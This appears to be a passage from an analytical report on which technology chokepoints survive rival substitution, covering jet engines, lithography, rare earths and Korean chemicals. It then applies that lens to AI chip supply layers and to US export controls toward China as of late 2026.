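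Whether a good-enough substitute exists is the easiest factor to misuse, because anyone can call a product good enough once buyers have accepted it. To predict whether buyers will accept a substitute, an analyst has to start from their requirements, such as how many hours an air force needs an engine to run between overhauls.

### The cases side by side

Most entries in the next table are judgements. China is the buyer in the first five rows and the supplier of rare earths and magnets in the next two. In the last two, Korea buys from Japan.

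| Product | When errors show | Hard parts | Would a worse product serve? | Buyer's other sources | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter engines | Months to years | Many | Yes, if the air force accepts it | Russia sold engines and assembly lines | Chinese engines in most new types |
| Airliner engines | Years | Many | Rarely, for airlines with a choice | None outside the West | Western engines in all Chinese airliners |
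| Immersion DUV machines | Hours to months | Many | Yes, for older types of chip | Installed ASML machines, Japanese parts | Chinese production just starting |
| EUV machines | Hours to months | Even more | Perhaps, if reliable | Salvaged parts | A Chinese prototype, no chips |
| High-end machine tools | Minutes to years | Several | Often | Makers in several countries, resale | Chinese machines improving, many with foreign controllers |
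| Separated rare earths | Weeks | Few | Sometimes | Plants in several countries | China's share slipping from about 90 percent |
| Sintered magnets | Days to years | Few | Sometimes | A few makers, mainly in Japan | China still dominant |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Days to months | Few | Only for less demanding steps | Korean and Chinese makers | Korean acid has replaced much of the Japanese |
| EUV photoresist | Days to months | Several ingredients | Rarely | A partly Japanese-owned supplier in Belgium | Japanese companies still dominant |

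Fighter and airliner engines both need single-crystal blades and years of running, and the Chinese state paid for both, so neither complexity nor money can explain why only the fighter engine has replaced imports. The air force could accept a short engine life, grant its own approval and fly with Russian engines in the meantime. Because it had all three advantages at once, comparing the two engines cannot establish which mattered most. The fighter engine, the WS-10, also had a head start of roughly two decades over the airliner engine, the CJ-1000A. The next few years will offer a cleaner test of how much qualification matters. If foreign airlines order the CJ-1000A soon after China approves it, service records matter less than the industry believes.

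In lithography, only ASML makes EUV machines, which have more hard-to-make parts than DUV machines. China also had hundreds of DUV machines to run and study but no complete EUV machine. However, EUV may look like the stronger chokepoint only because it is newer. One of the prototypes behind China's new DUV machine resembled a model that ASML introduced in 2008, so China took about 18 years to reach production. The same delay counted from 2019, when the first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale, would end in 2037, so nobody can rule out this explanation before the late 2030s.

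The two Korean chemicals come closest to a controlled experiment. Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound whose purity a laboratory can measure, while resist is a mixture whose ingredients its maker has to adjust to one another. *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists resins, monomers, light-sensitive initiators, solvents and additives among the ingredients of the resists used for display panels. So the number of hard parts fits the outcome here. But Japan also licensed exports of hydrogen fluoride far more sparingly than exports of resist, which gave Korean chipmakers a stronger reason to replace it, and Korea's Soulbrain already had most of the skill needed to make it.

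In all three pairs, the supplier lost leverage where the buyer could turn to another source. The number of hard parts fits the outcome in two pairs, and the rival's money doesn't differ within any pair. This is weak evidence, because a factor with no influence would still have a one in eight chance of fitting the outcome in all three pairs. With nine factors, we would expect about one to do so by luck alone.

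### The problem with studying survivors

These five technologies were chosen for comparison because suppliers kept control of them for a long time. Choosing cases this way can make any common feature look like a cause. Suppose that 100 chokepoints existed in 1990, that 10 survive, and that 9 of the 10 depend heavily on tacit skill. If 81 of the 90 that disappeared depended on it just as heavily, the share is 90 percent in both groups, so skill does not predict survival, even though it would look decisive to someone who studied only the survivors.

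A fairer sample would list dependencies at one date, before anyone knew which would last. China's *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper run under the science ministry, published something close to this in 2018, profiling 35 technologies that China had to import because it could not make them well enough or make enough of them. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists them all on one page, from lithography machines and microchips to battery separators, underwater connectors and the steel for landing gear.

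The sample probably over-represents painful cases. According to China Policy, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, used the articles to argue that Chinese science was much further behind than propaganda suggested. The sample also leaves out every dependence that China had ended before 2018. The items are not independent of one another, since Defense One (2024) counts eight that concern the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Two items, a laboratory method for studying RNA and airworthiness standards, are hardly products.

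### How many of the 35 China has overcome

The highest count comes from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, whose *The Art of Governance* (2026) credits China with "fundamental breakthroughs" in 32 of the 35 "stranglehold" technologies. A Chinese article translated in Zhang's *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (2025) reported breakthroughs or partial progress in 60 to 70 percent of them, or 21 to 24 technologies.

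Even the lower count is generous. The article credits the toolmaker SMEE with delivering a 28 nm immersion machine, but no chipmaker used it. It also rates the WS-15 fighter engine as equal to its American counterpart, but the upgraded J-20s that rehearsed for the latest Zhuhai air show still had the older WS-10.

A country can learn to make a component and still depend on foreign suppliers, as China did with ballpoint pen tips. In 2011 its science ministry launched a project to make the tips domestically. The Asymmetric, a newsletter on industrial policy, recounts that a state steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of public money. But pen makers hardly used the new tips, which did not suit their Swiss machines or their Japanese and German ink. The market was also too small to justify a new production line. China reportedly still imported 80 percent of its tips years later.

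In *Strengthening Industrial Foundation of China*, a more sober review of a different, longer list, Chinese engineers Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) report that China has completed more than half of a 2021 catalogue of basic industrial products. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the review and helped prepare the catalogue, so this is not an outside audit. But Chen, Gan and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese products still fall short in reliability, consistency and stability.

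The USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, reaches a similar overall view. It examined ten technologies in the *Made in China 2025* plan and found that China had met or exceeded many of its ambitious targets. The commission has no reason to flatter China, but it may be inclined to stress Chinese strength because its job is to warn of it.

Most of the 35 dependencies have therefore probably weakened a great deal, though nobody outside China seems to have checked them one by one. If 60 percent ended in the seven years to 2025, they disappeared at an average rate of about 12 percent a year:

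**0.40^(1/7) ≈ 0.88 remaining after each year**

At that rate, half of them were gone in a little over five years. The rest should last longer because the easier ones went first.

### Which kinds fell and which remain

Many of the dependencies that ended involved a single material or component with a large market in China. One example is indium tin oxide targets, which display makers use to deposit transparent conductors. In 2018 Chinese companies could make targets no more than 800 mm wide, while foreign companies made them 1,200 mm wide and nearly 3 metres long. Small Chinese companies could not afford a suitable imported machine, which cost 10 million yuan. Chen and colleagues report that Chinese targets have since forced Japanese suppliers to cut their prices by 80 percent.

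The market for lidar sensors in self-driving cars shifted even faster. Velodyne, a U.S. company, had more than 80 percent of it in 2018, according to CSET. By 2025, Zhang reports, the Chinese makers Hesai and RoboSense were competitive worldwide.

The main bearing of a tunnel-boring machine fits two of the factors poorly. It is several metres across, takes hundreds of production steps, and can fail deep underground after months of digging. Chen and colleagues credit China with producing the world's largest bearing of this type, even though slow feedback should have protected the German and Swedish makers. China also now makes most of the world's tunnel-boring machines. The Business Times' *China's message to its rivals* (2026) reported in early November that export controls due in December would probably let Beijing decide whether India may buy the machines.

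China has had more difficulty replacing imported scientific instruments. In 2018 it spent a little over 100 million dollars a year on scanning electron microscopes, and domestic makers had 5 to 10 percent of the market. That would give them at most about 10 million dollars in annual sales to fund research and a service network. Zhang's article still put imports at over 90 percent of high-end instruments in 2025. Airworthiness certification also remains a chokepoint, because China cannot issue European or American approvals.

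The other surviving chokepoints are mostly in chipmaking and software. *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists core components, advanced chip processes and high-end software. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in 2025 in deposition, etching, cleaning and ion implantation, while lithography stayed among their weakest fields. They also lost share in all the main types of tool for assembling, testing and packaging chips, so a rival can lose ground in some areas while catching up in others.

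Counting imports alone would give a much longer list of dependencies. Caixin Global (2026) reports 158 categories of goods in which China was still more than 30 percent dependent on the United States. Few of these can be chokepoints, because a buyer that gets 30 percent of a product from one country usually has other sellers.

### Display panels and solar cells

Liquid-crystal displays once had many features of a lasting chokepoint. Factories cost billions of dollars, production takes many delicate steps, and Japanese companies had years of experience before Korean and Taiwanese companies overtook them. But mainland China shipped 33 percent of the world's panels in 2017, more than any other country. Its largest maker, BOE, bought a Korean panel business in 2003 and later operated 16 panel factories.

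Several of the nine factors favoured the newcomers. The panel market was worth about 100 billion dollars, so it had room for many factories. Panel makers could buy most of their equipment from willing suppliers. Faulty pixels were visible as soon as a panel was switched on, and television makers did not require long service records. State funding then kept Chinese makers in business through years of losses. The earlier leaders lost their lead even though plants were expensive and production was complicated.

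Much of the industry's leverage moved to the suppliers of materials and machines. In 2018 only one or two companies made the tiny spheres that hold a panel's glass sheets apart. Japan's Canon Tokki dominated the market for the machines that deposit the light-emitting layers of high-end screens, and built perhaps a dozen a year. Zhang's article lists the spheres as replaced and describes Chinese deposition machines as serious challengers.

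Western and Japanese companies led the early solar industry, but Chinese companies now dominate it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that a draft rule of October 2026 would add 12 solar technologies to China's list of technologies banned or restricted for export. According to The Business Times, the new controls could make it much harder for American and other companies to set up competing factories. A study limited to technologies where the original leaders still have control would leave out solar.

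### When a buyer pays for a substitute

The cases suggest that suppliers lose leverage by using it. A simple rule shows why. A buyer should invest in a substitute when:

**probability of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > extra cost of the substitute**

Suppose a cut-off would cost a country 10 billion dollars, and maintaining a domestic substitute would cost an extra 500 million a year. If the country puts the chance of a cut-off at 1 percent a year, its expected loss is 100 million dollars a year and it should keep importing. At 5 percent, the expected loss equals the cost of the substitute. If the supplier stops one shipment as a warning and the buyer raises its estimate to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to 2 billion a year, four times the cost of the substitute.

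In this example, the supplier keeps its customer only while the customer expects to be cut off less than once in twenty years. If the customer loses that trust and starts building a substitute that takes five years, a refusal to supply would still hurt it during those years, and the supplier has some reason to use its leverage before it expires.

Under this rule, the most damaging chokepoints are not necessarily the most durable. If the loss doubled to 20 billion dollars, the supplier's threat would be twice as powerful, but the buyer would start investing in a substitute at a probability of 2.5 percent instead of 5. The supplier is protected when a substitute is very expensive or very slow to develop, as with EUV machines.

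Private companies often invest too late by this rule. If the 10 billion dollar loss falls equally on 50 companies, each stands to lose 200 million. At a 20 percent risk, each company's expected loss is 40 million a year, so none would pay 500 million alone, but a government or a buyers' association could. This is roughly why JOGMEC, the Japanese state agency, financed a rare-earth supplier that carmakers had no reason to pay for individually.

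The rule doesn't easily explain why Korean chipmakers relied on Japanese hydrogen fluoride before 2019. They imported about 73 million dollars' worth a year. Even if Korean acid had cost twice as much and a stoppage only 10 billion dollars, switching would have been worthwhile at any risk of a cut-off above 0.7 percent a year. Either they thought a cut-off was almost impossible or, more likely, they counted the risk of a contaminated batch as part of the substitute's cost. Japan's restrictions raised their estimate of the cut-off risk but didn't change their estimate of the contamination risk.

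### Coercion in economic models

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model a dominant country that threatens to withdraw its trade or finance unless others do what it wants. Economies of scale make the dominant country a better supplier, so other suppliers are poor replacements. To guard against the threat, other countries protect some of their own industries, even at a cost. Each country may gain from doing this, but when all do it without coordinating, trade breaks up more than is good for them as a group.

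The model also implies that power rises steeply as one country approaches control of the entire supply. A standard formula for buyers who can partly replace one source with another shows the effect. If the supplier's share of the market is s, and buyers find other sources moderately good replacements (an elasticity of substitution of 3), losing that supplier multiplies the cost of the input by:

**1 / √(1 − s)**

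China's share of magnet rare-earth refining was 91 percent in 2024 and 85 percent in 2025. The cost rises to 3.3 times its previous level at the 2024 share and 2.6 times at the 2025 share, so losing those six percentage points would have removed about a third of the increase. Going from 50 to 44 percent would lower the multiple only from 1.41 to 1.34. The first few refineries outside China may therefore reduce its leverage much more than their small output suggests, provided that buyers can switch between sources. Hardly any buyers of dysprosium can do so yet.

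### Rivals that invest anyway

If a rival will build its own industry regardless, a supplier gains nothing by holding back. China's record lends this objection considerable support. China Leadership Monitor traces large Chinese programmes to reduce foreign dependence through the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, including a 2006 plan that stated this aim explicitly. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over 150 billion dollars in Chinese government support for chips between 2014 and 2030. That spending began eight years before the broad American controls of October 2022.

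China also rose in solar power and electric cars without foreign export controls to provoke it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how Tesla's purchases improved Chinese suppliers, which now serve Tesla's competitors. It also cites a report that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had moved to Chinese rivals. A rival can also learn from continued supply, though the paper does not claim that export controls would have prevented this.

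But decades of state programmes had not made Chinese companies buy Chinese parts. CSET found in the 2018 articles that many companies, including state-owned ones, chose foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and that laboratory breakthroughs often failed to reach the market. The Jamestown Foundation dates the self-reliance strategy's real momentum to the American scrutiny of Huawei. In terms of the investment rule, the government had long feared a cut-off, but most companies had not.

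CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives three reasons why Chinese companies now buy more domestic chips: they want protection against new controls, the government presses them to, and the chips have improved. Controls directly explain only the first, though they probably strengthened the other two, as they did in lithography. China probably already wanted to supply itself, but refusing to sell to it gave Chinese suppliers domestic customers sooner. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

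### Ranking the factors by their evidence

Unity among suppliers is the best-supported predictor. It fits all three pairs, and Russia's machine-tool imports recovered largely because China kept selling. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes toolmakers in other countries winning Chinese customers after the United States acted alone. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, cites a European Commission study which found that American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent while other countries stepped in. Klement infers that the bans failed to slow China, because its share of the world chip industry grew by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. That growth doesn't establish this, since most of those years came before the strictest controls and nobody knows how fast the share would have grown without any. Sales by other suppliers relieve the rival's shortage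 at once, but they also reduce demand for its domestic products.

The next factor is qualification, the process by which buyers test and approve a new supplier's product. Korean companies that could already make the restricted chemicals needed orders more than research, and CSET's reading of the 35 articles suggests that Chinese buyers are also reluctant to switch to domestic products. Chinese officials evidently see the same problem. According to Chen and colleagues, two government bodies have rewarded state-owned companies since 2022 for being the first to use new domestic products. Qualification quickly becomes less of a barrier once a cut-off leaves buyers without the product they trust.

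A protected home market ranks close to qualification as a predictor, because it gives a newcomer customers it would otherwise lack. Russia's toolmakers had to compete with cheap Chinese imports, and their experience suggests that sanctions do little for a domestic industry without reserved customers. The evidence for money alone is weaker. USCC's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) credits "massive state funding" together with planning and a willingness to adjust policy. Every Chinese success in this report had public money, but public money also paid for the pen tips that went unused.

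Whether a good-enough substitute will do explains the outcomes for fighter engines and DUV machines well, but it explains little about hydrogen fluoride, where the Korean acid was about as pure as the Japanese. The number of hard parts is consistent with the lithography and Korean chemicals cases and with Gilli and Gilli's history of weapons. However, it does not distinguish fighter engines from airliner engines, and having many hard parts did not protect the suppliers of display panels. Both factors probably affect how long a rival needs more than whether it succeeds.

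There is a convincing explanation for why suppliers keep their leverage when errors are slow to appear, but few clean comparisons test it. Turbine blades and the persistent gap in the reliability of Chinese components support the idea, while the tunnel-boring bearing counts against it. Market size explains why nobody has financed a second EUV maker and perhaps why microscopes remain imported. Governments can override this constraint, as they are now doing for rare earths.

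Leakage clearly helps a rival. Former ASML engineers and salvaged parts helped China build an EUV prototype years sooner than it could have without them. It is unclear how many years they saved, because there is no comparable project without such help.

How fast the leader improves its product is the predictor with the least evidence behind it, though many policymakers rely on it. Leaders improve their products fastest when those products are young, which is also when rivals have had little time to copy them. Hydrogen fluoride and fighter engines of the AL-31F's generation were old when their suppliers lost control, whereas EUV resist and EUV machines are new. The available cases therefore don't show whether EUV suppliers have kept control because they improve quickly or because their products are new.

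## AI chips: which layers of hardware supply work as chokepoints

China's lack of EUV machines limits the AI chips it can make, but fabrication is only one of the layers an AI developer depends on. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Companies have to design those chips, make them, attach fast memory, package the parts, wire the chips together, write software for them and supply electricity. American and allied companies lead in most of these layers, but China has serious trouble replacing only advanced fabrication and memory.

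### Chip design and design software

The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), its chips make up about half of the AI chips installed worldwide and provide up to two-thirds of the total computing capacity. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. The research group Epoch AI reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. Analysts use the H100, a chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

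Google's success shows that a rich company can design a competitive AI chip without Nvidia. Huawei, Cambricon and several other Chinese companies also design AI chips, and production holds them back more than design does.

Chip designers need software to lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens sell most of it. A newcomer such as China's Empyrean has to adapt its tools to each manufacturing process, which requires a chipmaker's cooperation. The United States restricted sales of this software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July, during a dispute in which it also suspended jet-engine sales. A longer ban would work slowly, because designers could keep using the copies they had until they needed tools for a new process.

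### Fabrication and compound yield

Taiwan's TSMC makes the leading chips for Nvidia, Google and AMD. Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines but make far fewer of these chips. China's nearest alternative is SMIC, whose best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030 because SMIC has no EUV machines.

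The gap matters more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. Each production step spoils some of the chips, and the losses compound. If a process has 100 steps and each one leaves 99 percent of the chips intact, the share that survives is:

**0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent**

A process with 1,000 steps would need 99.9 percent at each step to do as well.

A larger chip is also more likely to contain a defect. In the earlier comparison of EUV and DUV lithography, each pass spoiled 1 percent of the chips, so ten EUV passes left 90 percent intact and forty DUV passes left 67 percent. A chip six times as large offers six times as many places for a defect, so the shares become:

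**0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 with EUV, and 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09 with DUV**

Huawei shrank its chips because a smaller piece of silicon (die) is less likely to contain a defect. Its 2025 model, the Ascend 910C, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same density of defects, about 18 percent of the larger Ascend dies would work and about 35 percent of the smaller ones, so a wafer of the smaller dies would provide twice as much usable silicon. Real losses are smaller, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones.

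SMIC can still make a lot of dies without EUV. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. The lack of EUV therefore does not currently limit the number of chips Huawei can get, though it does make them slower and more expensive.

### High-bandwidth memory

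An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by placing stacks of memory dies beside the processor and connecting them to it with thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia takes about 52 percent of the world's output in 2026.

Yield compounds here too, so if 98 percent of the layers bond properly, only 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks will work. China's main memory maker, CXMT, and the smaller XMC are trying to learn the process, but their products are about two generations behind. Downing wrote in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping it without naming a source (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026).

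Huawei has found a substitute for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in part of the work of running AI models. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte moved to or from memory. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading its parameters from memory each time. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is meant for the first stage and probably uses slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950DT, which uses the same processor dies, handles the second stage and needs HBM.

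Prices reflect how scarce that memory is. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about 37,000 dollars) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about 20,000 dollars, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT. At the September price, the B300 offers about six times as much, if it still costs 40,000 dollars. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM. Huawei's researchers plan to present their own HBM design in February, but the problem of making it in volume would remain.

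### Packaging, networking, software and power

A packaging plant mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC does this for Nvidia, and each failed package wastes all the expensive parts in it. China is fairly strong here, because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged foreign chips for decades. Export controls also don't cover most of the machines that bond dies to each other. Besi, a leading maker of one type, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. Huawei wants to stack processor dies vertically to make up for SMIC's larger transistors, but does not plan to do so in AI chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to do it in 2028 with denser dies.

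Huawei competes best in networking. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, each of which can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others even when all are sending at once. Huawei already links 384 weaker chips in this way and planned to ship a system of 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, data between distant chips passes through shared switches, which can become congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to tell how much this congestion slows the system.

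Nvidia has improved its programming software, CUDA, through years of work with the leading AI companies, which find bottlenecks for it to fix. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. CUDA makes Nvidia's chips more attractive to buyers, but it is a weak chokepoint by itself. Google's engineers do without it, and Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to help Huawei improve CANN.

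Nobody outside China controls its electricity supply. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecast that power demand from Chinese data centres would grow 25 percent that year, but China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. It can therefore run less efficient chips, though with higher electricity bills.

### American rules in December 2026

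The United States first required licences for the fastest AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but communicated more slowly. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the next revision of the rules restricted these chips too. In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and those controls remain in force.

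Policy on chips has reversed several times since then. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200 if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the American government. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The rule does not cover newer, faster chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell series.

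China did not welcome the offer. Its authorities asked technology companies to consider domestic chips first, Asia Times reports. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the third quarter of 2026. By November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns chips outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere abroad will provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it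 handles. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold equals:

**12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s**

Renting a Chinese developer enough racks to train a leading model now requires a licence, though a small Chinese company can still rent a few without one. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce.

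### How much computing China can make

Estimates of Chinese production have varied widely. American officials thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI now puts the figure at 800,000. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia.

Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950 calculates about half as fast as the H100, and Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times faster than the 950 on the 4-bit numbers that many models now use. Huawei's 1.5 million chips therefore equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the share is only 6 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for export controls, had earlier forecast 4 percent for 2026, assuming Huawei would make 2 million chips.

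Most of Huawei's output does not depend on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI breaks it down into 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. If Downing is right that volume production of Chinese HBM had not begun by late November, 240,000 is probably too high.

To see what China could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and pairs 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to have narrowed the first gap while Nvidia's faster chips widen the second:

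**73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times as much computing in 2026, and 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times in 2028**

These figures depend on assumptions about factories that have not yet opened, but even at the extremes of the range, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much. Huawei does better when output is measured by how fast its chips can move data to and from memory. By that measure, its output from Chinese HBM is 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

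### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented computing

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months before the American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them and will have used up its share by the end of 2026. It also reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Stockpiles like these helped Huawei increase production while the rules were supposed to limit it, so 2027 will be a better test of the memory controls than 2025 or 2026.

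Smugglers have also brought finished chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached the country illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. For 2024 alone, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

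Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips would provide more computing for the same power.

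Nanos and colleagues also report that the servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. These prices are better evidence of illegal shipments than their comparison of Chinese and Taiwanese trade totals. Those totals would differ even if every shipment were legal, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first.

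Renting chips was simpler and, until November, often legal. Megaspeed, a data-centre company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for sites in Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in the region (The Irish Times, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). Chinese cloud companies have themselves been expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Caixin Global, 2026).

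The new rule has already disrupted this business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the value of delayed or cancelled cloud projects at 12.58 billion dollars. However, Nanos and colleagues note that under the rule Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Which layers should stay scarce

The predictors from the older technologies give different answers for different layers. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

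| Layer | Main suppliers | Nearest Chinese alternative | Hold over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon | Weak |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Empyrean | Moderate, for new processes |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC, with half the transistor density | Strong |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | Strong, but likely to weaken |
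| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Weak |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom | Huawei | Weak |
| Programming software | Nvidia | Huawei's CANN | Moderate, and falling with use |
| Power | Local utilities | China's own grid | None |

In the other technologies, unity among suppliers best predicted whether they would keep their leverage, and the suppliers of fabrication and memory have that unity. TSMC and the three memory makers all depend on American technology, so American rules bind them even though only Micron is American. Fabrication should stay scarce as long as China has no EUV machines, because none of the workarounds gives SMIC smaller transistors.

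Memory looks like a less durable chokepoint. Its makers find most faults within weeks, through electrical tests, whereas turbine-blade makers may wait years to find theirs. The market is also large enough for several producers, and Chinese buyers badly want a domestic source. SemiAnalysis expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to increase its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. But the three leading producers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, so China could make plenty of HBM and still have a small share of the world's supply.

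### Capability and quantity

A supplier could use these chokepoints to stop a rival from having any capable AI system or to limit how much computing the rival has. The first is no longer possible. Chinese developers have trained models good enough for many American start-ups to rely on, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's computing at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million, and a training run on 50,000 of them would use 2.5 percent.

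The evidence for leverage over quantity is much stronger. Five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing, and Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI), more than twice the rough total for China. A developer with less computing can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, even if its best model is almost as good. Quantity could also come to determine how capable a developer's models are if the largest training runs grow faster than China's supply. A developer with half the chips it wants can still train a smaller model or take longer, whereas an airline cannot fly an aircraft if it cannot buy an engine for it.

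### Restrict or sell

Supporters of restrictions argue that every chip sold to China narrows the American lead. TrendForce reports a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that 3 million H200s would give China computing power in 2026 that its own factories could not match in a year's output until at least 2028 or 2029. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule could permit at most one million. Even that many would exceed Huawei's whole output for 2026, since an H200 calculates as fast as an H100. Actual sales were much smaller. The 2.4 billion dollars' worth sold in the third quarter would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of 30,000 dollars each.

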